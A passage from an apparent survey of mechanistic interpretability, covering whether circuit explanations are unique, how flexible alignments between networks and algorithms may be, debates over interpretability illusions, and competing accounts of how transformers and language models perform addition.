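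The definition removes the variety that comes from one interpretation having many circuits. It doesn't determine which interpretation of a given circuit is correct, and more of the variety in the XOR network came from circuits having several interpretations. The definition also depends on which alignments are allowed. If any alignment is allowed, even a useless interpretation fits every circuit.

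### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation does not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a system. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but give the same predictions for every experiment, so nobody has to choose between them.

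Competing circuits usually make different predictions about some interventions. In the network with two copies of $X$, the circuits "$A$ alone" and "$B$ alone" predict the same outputs until someone intervenes. An engineer who trusts the first and disables $A$ to stop the behaviour will find that the behaviour continues. For control, the choice between explanations matters when they disagree about an intervention that someone might make. The pragmatic reply works for a stated set of uses, and *Dead Salmons*, though sympathetic to pragmatism, asks researchers to state that set. Once they have chosen the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, there is a fact about which explanation does best.

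When several algorithms pass the same tests, the problem is greater for people who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm. *Dead Salmons* argues that they may well be right, but that they can't claim to have found the algorithm unless the evidence singles it out.

Another response is to set stricter standards for explanations. The usual choice is sparsity, but the proof shows that it can fail. Méloux and colleagues add that it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. They see more promise in a fuller version of causal abstraction, which would require researchers to account for every low-level state and justify anything they leave out. They also point to a framework from cognitive neuroscience for validating each explanation in several independent ways.

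Some evidence suggests that stricter tests leave fewer possible explanations. Single-component interventions distinguished $A$ from $B$, and training on several gates reduced the number of explanations of the small networks. Chen and colleagues found the same effect with the Edge Pruning method. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. But two circuits that overlap by 34% are still far from identical, and no study of a language model has shown that its criteria leave only one explanation.

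*Dead Salmons* also recommends a comparison with randomised networks. This can expose a method that finds explanations where there is nothing to explain, but two incompatible explanations may both pass this test.

Researchers can instead report the tie. For the two copies of $X$, recovery alone supports the statement "either component is enough", and *Dead Salmons* would have researchers publish that statement instead of picking one component. For language models, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running discovery at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. Mahale proposes a stricter rule for official documents: list the defensible analyses, and file a claim only if a large enough share of them supports it. The required share was 80% at the loosest tolerance in the study, but the most common statement about GPT-2 small reached only 41%.

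## How much freedom the mapping from network to model may have

Any test of whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings between the two the researcher allows. If the mapping can be complicated enough, the network and the algorithm may agree because of the mapping rather than anything the network does. Philosophers ran into the same problem decades ago when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

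### Does a rock compute?

An early view was that an object carries out a computation if its physical states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to meet, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in four minutes. If we label the first and third "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. Similar labels would work for almost any object and any automaton.

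Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping must also respect counterfactuals. An automaton's rules determine what would have happened from a different starting state, but the labels on the rock cover only the states it actually went through. He also required that the automaton's state be divided into components, that each component correspond to its own part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among those parts mirror the rules.

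Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction still allows trivial mappings if the alignment may use any invertible function. This holds even though causal abstraction seems to meet both demands by giving each high-level variable its own group of network variables and requiring the predictions to hold under interventions.

### The theorem and its premises

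Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a layer's activations before it assigns coordinates to variables. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible recoding of the activations, not just a rotation, and make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
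3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm. It has a neuron for each variable, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment that reaches 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), even when several variables are swapped at once.

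The addition task, where the base was 4 + 2 + 8 and the source 3 + 9 + 5, illustrates the idea of the proof. Each input gets its own code number, such as 428 for the base and 395 for the source. By the second assumption, a recoding can turn the activations on each input into coordinates that all hold that input's code. The first coordinate is assigned to the variable $X + Y$, and the second is left spare. The base has the coordinates (428, 428), and replacing its first coordinate with the source's gives (395, 428).

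No ordinary run produces such a mismatched pair, so we are free to choose which activation vector it stands for. The pair determines the algorithm's prediction, because the first code gives $X + Y = 12$ and the second gives $Z = 8$, which add up to 20. By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the rest of the network output 20, so we let the pair stand for that vector. The network then gives the predicted answer even if it never computes a partial sum. If we had assigned the first coordinate to $X + Z$ instead, we would have chosen a vector that makes the network output 10.

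The recoding has to be invertible, so every mismatched pair needs its own vector. There are always enough vectors, because a list of inputs takes up a negligible share of the possible activation vectors. The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap. The recoding is in effect a lookup table for the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output the answer listed there.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, since a layer that had really discarded the numbers could not supply the codes. Sutter and colleagues prove that this assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail, because some language models cannot output every token in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare in practice.

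*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point without the lookup table. If an algorithm matches a network under interventions, it also matches any invertible recoding of that network, including one that spreads each variable across all the coordinates. Exact agreement therefore does not establish where the network represents a variable.

### Perfect scores in random networks

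The theorem proves that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments by gradient descent. For the recoding, they used reversible neural networks, which are invertible by construction and become more flexible with more or wider layers.

The first experiments used small networks trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, IIA for the two equality relations dropped sharply in the third layer, much as in the original DAS study. With a more flexible ten-layer recoding, it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher using rotations would conclude that the relations are available early and harder to find later, but this pattern disappears with the flexible recoding.

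In untrained networks, the most flexible recoding still reached an IIA above 80% on this task. For one algorithm, in which the high-level model stored only the identity of the first object, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of recoding. The original DAS study suggested that trained networks discard the objects, but Sutter and colleagues found signs that the identity is still in the activations. They attribute the low IIA to the limited capacity of their recoding.

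The IOI experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named, and it output the other name. Flexible recodings reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, which violates the fifth assumption. The recodings can still succeed because a swap can give the network any activation vector that yields the name the algorithm predicts. The network's own ability matters only in runs without a swap.

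The recoding needed less flexibility as training progressed. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer recoding was nearly perfect before, during and after that point. Recodings with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and a linear one came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. A high IIA from the eight-layer recoding is therefore no evidence that the model uses the algorithm. The fall in required complexity is better evidence that training changed something relevant, though it doesn't distinguish this algorithm from others.

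### What a linear alignment assumes

The theorem does not apply to DAS because a rotation cannot serve as a lookup table. Once the researcher has fixed the directions, the directions determine the result of every swap, so the researcher cannot choose a separate result for each pair of inputs.

The restriction requires an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues distinguish three cases. Aligning variables with whole neurons assumes that each neuron, or group of neurons, has its own role. Aligning them with directions assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. A flexible recoding assumes neither. Because DAS looks for linear subspaces, it can miss a variable that the network stores in a curved form.

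Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store information non-linearly. The networks were trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, and they encode each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. Two symbols at different positions can then lie along the same line, and no rotation separates symbol from position. But the three knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model realises a causal variable non-linearly. They give a reason to expect linear storage, at least as a rule of thumb, which is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can extract.

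Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted alignments the non-linear representation dilemma, because a linear alignment may miss real variables while an unrestricted one finds every variable. They are inclined to favour linear alignments for IOI, where the linear scores followed the model's ability most closely, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Linearity also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues mapped variables only to neurons and still found many perfect alignments for the XOR network.

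### A patch that opens a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that linear alignments can also mislead, because a patch along a direction can change the output as predicted even if the network never uses that direction to carry the variable.

Consider a network that copies a number $x$ to its output along one path. Beside that path sits a component with two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first always equals $x$, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, but the network would add twice its value to the output if it ever changed. The network's output is therefore

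$$y = x + 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2$$

and the component contributes nothing in any ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant.

Take $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source, so that the component's activations are (1, 0) and (5, 0). Now patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(1, 0) + \big[v \cdot (4, 0)\big]\, v = (1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)$$

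The output becomes $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, as if the component had passed on the source's number. Patching $h_1$ alone, $h_2$ alone or both together leaves the output at 1. Patching along the diagonal direction changes the output because $h_1$ differs between the inputs and $h_2$ affects the output, although the two are unconnected in the network's own computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. The S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and the Name Movers read this signal from layer 9 onwards. The MLP of layer 8 lies between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. It has 3,072 activations but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP, and another in the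 residual stream after it, that carried the order of the names. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in that order. The table shows how far the logit difference fell, with 100% meaning that the preference for the right name disappeared on average.

| What the patch replaces | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
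| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

(In the residual stream, no direction is disconnected from everything, so "disconnected" there means that the three Name Movers' queries do not read it.)

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot affect the MLP's output is removed. The effect of the direction in the residual stream hardly changes when the corresponding part is removed. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, whatever the MLP itself does.

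The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL closely resembles an intervention along one direction, especially in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention lost almost all of its effect. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

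### Illusion or geometry?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about the geometry of the network's activations, and they object to both the toy example and the experiments.

In the toy example of Makelov and colleagues, the path that copies $x$ is a third activation, $h_3$, in the same layer as the other two. They consider $h_3$ the faithful direction. Wu and colleagues apply the test from the table to $h_3$, removing the part that doesn't affect the layer's output. Patching from 5 into 1 along $h_3$ gives 5, but patching along the remaining part gives only 1.8, so the test would classify the faithful direction as an illusion.

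The figure of 1.8 comes from patching without rescaling, whereas Makelov and colleagues first rescale the remaining direction to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the drop larger, but the output works out to 5, so the drop disappears. The diagonal direction then also gives 5. With or without rescaling, the test fails to single out the illusory direction in this network.

The test does work if we count $h_3$ as a separate path around the component, as in the version above. Removing the disconnected part of the diagonal then leaves only $h_2$, and patching $h_2$ has no effect. An MLP in a transformer resembles this version, since the residual stream runs past it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs such boundaries between components. If we may rotate activations across the MLP and the residual stream together, the illusory direction can look like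 the natural one, and it is much harder to justify calling it an illusion. They defend the boundaries by pointing out that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work.

The experimental objections are about what counts as success. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as finding nothing. They think the logit measure exaggerates small changes. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components that each removed half of the preference would reliably change the answer. This argument is reasonable for a claim about a component's effect, but 4.2% is far too low for a high-level model claim, which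 has to predict the answer. In their own tests, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, so a researcher who used IIA would not have chosen the MLP.

That defence does not cover the experiments on facts, where patching along one direction often did change the answer. For these experiments, Wu and colleagues criticise how the directions were trained. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, so it supports no interesting high-level model and probably fails for other facts.

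Both sides agree that the patch changes the output through a route that carries little of the signal in ordinary runs, but they disagree about whether that route belongs in an explanation of the network. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported example as latent causal structure worth discovering. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might hold two meaningful signals that always cancel, but they find this unlikely because nearly every MLP along the way would then have to hold such a pair. Ordinary runs matter most for explaining how the model completes the sentence about Mary and John, and they support Makelov and colleagues' view, though someone who wants to control the model can still use the dormant route.

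### A part that does more than the whole

In the toy example, patching the diagonal adds 4 to the output, and patching the perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, subtracts 4. Replacing both activations leaves the output unchanged because the two effects cancel. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general version in *Whose Effect Is It?*: as long as the network responds approximately linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

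A strong result from DAS can partly reflect its usual training objective, which keeps rewarding greater confidence in the predicted answer and so favours directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally offset. In one small Qwen model that judged film reviews, copying a single learned direction of the final state moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that DAS aimed to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. This held at the final state in fourteen models, and at earlier layers in the models they examined there. At some of those earlier sites, DAS had an effect even though copying the whole state had no significant effect, mostly because the patch changed what later heads attended to.

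They recommend reporting the effect of the whole state beside that of any learned part. In the table above, the effect of the MLP direction exceeds that of the whole MLP by 55 points. But the effect of the residual-stream direction also exceeds that of the whole residual stream, by 17 points, and both sides of the dispute regard the residual stream as the right place to look. An excess is therefore a reason to examine a direction more closely, but it doesn't prove that the direction is spurious.

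The comparison is also fair only if copying the whole state should produce the predicted answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz chose tasks where it should. In MIB's multiple-choice task, copying the whole vector can transfer the source's answer letter along with the position of the right option, so a direction that isolates the position ought to do better. If two real signals cancel, copying the whole state has no effect and both signals will look like excess, just as ablation can miss a component that later layers compensate for.

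### Safeguards and what they catch

The most direct answer to the theorem is to limit the complexity of the alignment. Sun and Toneva, for example, allow only linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, so a map cannot succeed by amplifying a faint signal. But it is hard to say where to set the limit. Sutter and colleagues compare this with an older debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on the right limit. Plotting IIA against complexity for both the trained and an untrained network would at least let readers see how much the alignment contributes.

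Testing on new inputs is necessary but weaker than it sounds. The flexible recodings of Sutter and colleagues scored perfectly on sentences outside the training set, but failed when the test sentences used names that had never appeared in training. New values can therefore expose a lookup table that passes tests on new combinations of familiar values. They don't rule out a dormant route, however. Makelov and colleagues tested their IOI directions on different names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the MLP direction still had its effect. Such a route generalises because it depends on real differences between the inputs and on the real effects of later layers.

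Random networks are a good control for flexible alignments, as the perfect IOI scores in untrained models showed. For a claim about one component, it makes more sense to randomise only that component. An entirely random network has no Name Movers, so testing one could not have shown that the MLP's own weights were irrelevant to the direction's effect.

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted recodings, so that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm abstracts some permitted recoding of the network. They grant that if the class is unlimited, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. Such an alignment still gives the researcher modular control in principle, because one can set one variable without changing the others, but it may lack explanatory value.

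Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ holds the final answer, which the output copies. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but checking whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree recovers this. An invertible recoding therefore turns the circuit into the familiar tree, which checks each pair and then compares the results. Setting the first relation in the tree requires fixing $D_1$ in the circuit and also rewriting the rule for $D_2$. Geiger, Harding and Icard share the intuition that it would be odd to explain this circuit's success by the tree, even though the tree formally abstracts it.

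They argue that the intuition is about prediction. If we wanted to account only for one fixed set of inputs and outputs, the recoded tree would be enough. But researchers see only a sample of a system's behaviour, tasks are open-ended, and further training may change the system. A child who uses the tree to compare shapes and facial expressions should also be able to compare arrows, once the child can tell up from down. An alignment built from a lookup table gives no reason to expect this, because the table has no entries for arrows.

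This lets experiments address the question of which mappings to permit, but it doesn't settle the answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. They can cite some evidence for linear alignments. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that causal variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the price-range question with amounts in Turkish lira.

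## Rival accounts of how networks add numbers

Researchers have made unusually definite claims about how networks add, with formulas for each step. Their formulas for the same network sometimes differ, so addition is a good case for studying what it takes to establish which algorithm a network uses, and not only where in the network the computation happens.

### Adding angles

The best-understood case is modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The model was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and memorised them long before it could add the rest correctly, a delay researchers call grokking.

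Nanda and colleagues propose that the trained network turns numbers into angles. Let $w = 2\pi k/P$, where $P$ is the modulus and $k$ a whole number called the frequency. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ likewise.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

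3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

On a clock face, $P = 12$ and $k = 1$, so each hour is 30°. To find the time three hours after 10 o'clock, we add the angles for 10 and 3. The angle for 10 is 300°, which has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The angle for 3 is 90°, which has cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The correct answer, 1 o'clock, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 o'clock get 0.87, and 7 o'clock gets −1.

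With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer itself. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that is close on one circle is further away on the others.

The weights fit this description well. The matrix that turns numbers into vectors has sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The map from MLP neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

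The activations contain the products that the identities require. Nanda and colleagues measured $44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ along the direction that should hold $\cos(w(a+b))$ for $k = 14$. The coefficients are nearly equal in magnitude and opposite in sign, as they should be. The predicted cosine or sine explained 93% to 98% of the variance in each of the ten directions.

The ablations were stricter than usual because some replaced parts of the network with what those parts would compute under the algorithm. Formulas that each used a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons' outputs with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing them made the network worse than random guessing.

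That last result alone would support only a recovery claim about ten directions. The measured coefficients and the substitutions support a stronger claim, because those tests could have failed even if the activations were periodic. They show that the products exist but don't show how attention and the MLP form them.

### Clock and Pizza

A network can reach the same sums without multiplying. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained to add modulo 59. The first had ordinary attention, and the second had attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both placed the numbers on circles and answered every sum correctly. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first added angles, a method they named the Clock, and that the second used a different method, which they named the Pizza.

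The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. Measured from the centre of the clock face, the midpoints of 0 and 1 and of 10 and 3 both lie at 15°. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, on the opposite side of the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, so the line identifies the answer. The network then needs to double the angle, which turns both 15° and 195° into 30°. It can do this with absolute values, which its neurons compute easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

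The method has a weakness. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre itself, as it is for any two opposite numbers, so it contains no information about the answer. The two scores for a candidate answer $c$ differ by a factor that reflects this:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the networks. In a Pizza, only the sum of the two input vectors matters, so a small change to either vector should have the same effect on the output. The similarity between these effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other. The second measurement was how far the right answer's logit depended on the difference between the inputs, on a scale where 0 means that the difference accounts for all the variation. The network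 with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the other scored 0.85. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

Measuring a component's effect would not have told the two networks' algorithms apart. Both networks depend on their circles, so damaging a circle would harm both. Replacing the vector for 3 with the vector for 5 would make both networks answer 10 + 5 instead of 10 + 3, since this is the same as changing the input. One ablation did help, but only because the researchers knew to check accuracy separately for each difference between the inputs. When they kept a single circle, the accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to zero at particular differences, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. An average over all inputs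 would have hidden this.

Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by varying attention strength, and some networks in between may mix the two. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular representations, and the share was between 6% and 12% in transformers with two to four layers.

Researchers now dispute whether the Clock ever occurs in practice. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two trained networks and examined the totals that each MLP neuron receives before its non-linear step. They found two signs of a Pizza in both networks. The neurons for a given frequency formed the flat disc produced by adding two points on a circle, and they were most active when the two inputs were close together. They also prove that a Clock cannot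 arise if the neurons have a certain simple form, and report that neurons in trained networks almost always have that form.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the first network multiplies before its MLP. But the gradient and logit measurements still differ between the networks, so the two are not identical in every respect that matters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both more coarsely, as versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from several pieces of partial information about it. On that description, both networks use the same algorithm, and the dispute is about how each carries out one step of it.

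The choice of description can also hide an algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks that multiply modulo a prime use only a few frequencies when the numbers are written as powers of a suitable base and ordered by exponent. The networks had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that they had no tidy method, but the paper attributes this to looking for waves suited to addition. Ordering the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is $3^1$ and 2 is $3^2$, so their product is $3^3$, or 6.

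### Numbers as helices

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that at least some of this carries over to language models. That was not obvious, because language models learn addition from ordinary text, among thousands of other tasks. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly.

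"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies store a number as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 holds the last digit, and the one with period 2 records whether the number is odd. The paper tests this by fitting a helix to the activations and patching in the fitted values instead of the real ones. In GPT-J, restoring the real activation for the first number raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34. Restoring only the helix raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much. Nine dimensions chosen by a standard statistical method gave 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

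They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Patching 20 of the 448 heads reproduced 84% of the effect of patching them all. With all but about 1% of the neurons ablated, the model still completed 80% of the prompts, and replacing the remaining neurons' inputs with formulas based on the helix kept roughly 75% of that performance.

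There is good evidence that the models use helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, because the substitution test is hard to pass with the wrong encoding. These three quantities are variables in a high-level model. Calling the algorithm "Clock" is a stronger claim, because it specifies how the model gets from the first two helices to the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this step. The same step distinguishes Clock from Pizza, which also starts from circles and ends with the same sum.

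### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied two of the same models and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They analyzed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and repeated the analysis in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely.

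They first found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs, which had a faithfulness score of 0.96 when the outputs of all other components were replaced with averages. The score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. It does not measure accuracy, because a circuit could score well while giving a wrong number a slightly higher logit than the right one.

Within the later MLPs, 200 neurons per layer were enough for high faithfulness. Many responded in patterns a person could name. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others because the first number is even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule, counting a match when the prompts that most activated the neuron and the rule's prompts overlapped by more than 60%.

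Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and did less harm on other prompts. Disabling neurons from several of the rules that apply to a prompt did much more damage than disabling the same number of neurons from other rules. This supports claims about the components' effects that are unusually specific about when those effects occur, since the labels predicted which prompts would be most affected.

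The labels did not predict what Llama would answer instead, which a high-level model of it should do. Nikankin and colleagues also expected Llama to fail on prompts that too few rules cover, but the failed prompts had more matching neurons on average than the successful ones. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker on the failures. A more direct test would be to build a model from the labelled rules alone and check whether it gets the same sums right and wrong as Llama.

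### Graphs of a replacement model

Researchers at Anthropic studied addition with another method, which doesn't describe the original network directly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set it out in four steps:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. It uses millions of features, few of which are active at once, and people can often say what a feature responds to.
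2. Put these features in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, add whatever correction is needed to make every activation match the original, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors. This gives a local replacement model.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects every later feature and the output. Remove the weak connections, then group and label the remaining features by hand. The result is an attribution graph.

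Without the corrections, the largest replacement model for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a replacement model with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The corrections make the local replacement model's output match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

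Even a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the graph shows the model's actual mechanism. A transcoder feature can write to many layers at once, so it can replace a chain of steps with a single step. In one analogy about capital cities, a version with separate features for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph does not contain this loop, and if the original model does, the graph is wrong about the mechanism.

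To show that a claim about the local replacement also holds for the original network, researchers have to change the features' contributions in the original and check the consequences. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the original and the local replacement responded in similar directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

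Some of the checks are easier to pass than they look. The usual intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore treats changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. The experiments in *Circuit Tracing* also freeze attention, so they don't test what would happen if the intervention changed where the model attends. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, an outside replication on the Greater-Than task, supports the claim that the method can find interesting structure but hints that transcoders may divide up a mechanism differently.

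### Two routes to 95

The attribution graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main routes. One uses approximate sizes, so something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92. The other uses last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they single out 95. The feature for the second route acts like an entry in a memorised addition table.

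When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The graph contains no carrying step, and this kind of algorithm doesn't need one, because the approximate size already determines the tens digit. That may be one reason searches for a carry variable in other language models have had so little success.

Interventions in the original model gave partial support. Reversing the features for the 6 left the approximate route mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

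Swapping features gave a cleaner result. The same table feature, for "6 plus 9", is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Replacing it with the feature for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is close to an interchange intervention and is the right kind of evidence for a high-level model claim, but it comes from one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes.

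| Account | Main model | Strongest intervention | Left unexplained | Best-supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | A fitted helix has 86% of the real activation's effect | How the model combines two helices; about 25% of performance when formulas replace neuron inputs | High-level variables for the inputs and sum, but not the rule linking them |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Disabling one rule's neurons costs 29 points on its prompts | 9% of top neurons; which wrong answers the model gives | Recovery by a circuit, and effects of groups of neurons |
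| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swapping one feature changes 1995 to 1998 | No measured share for addition | A high-level model on individual prompts |

### How far the accounts disagree

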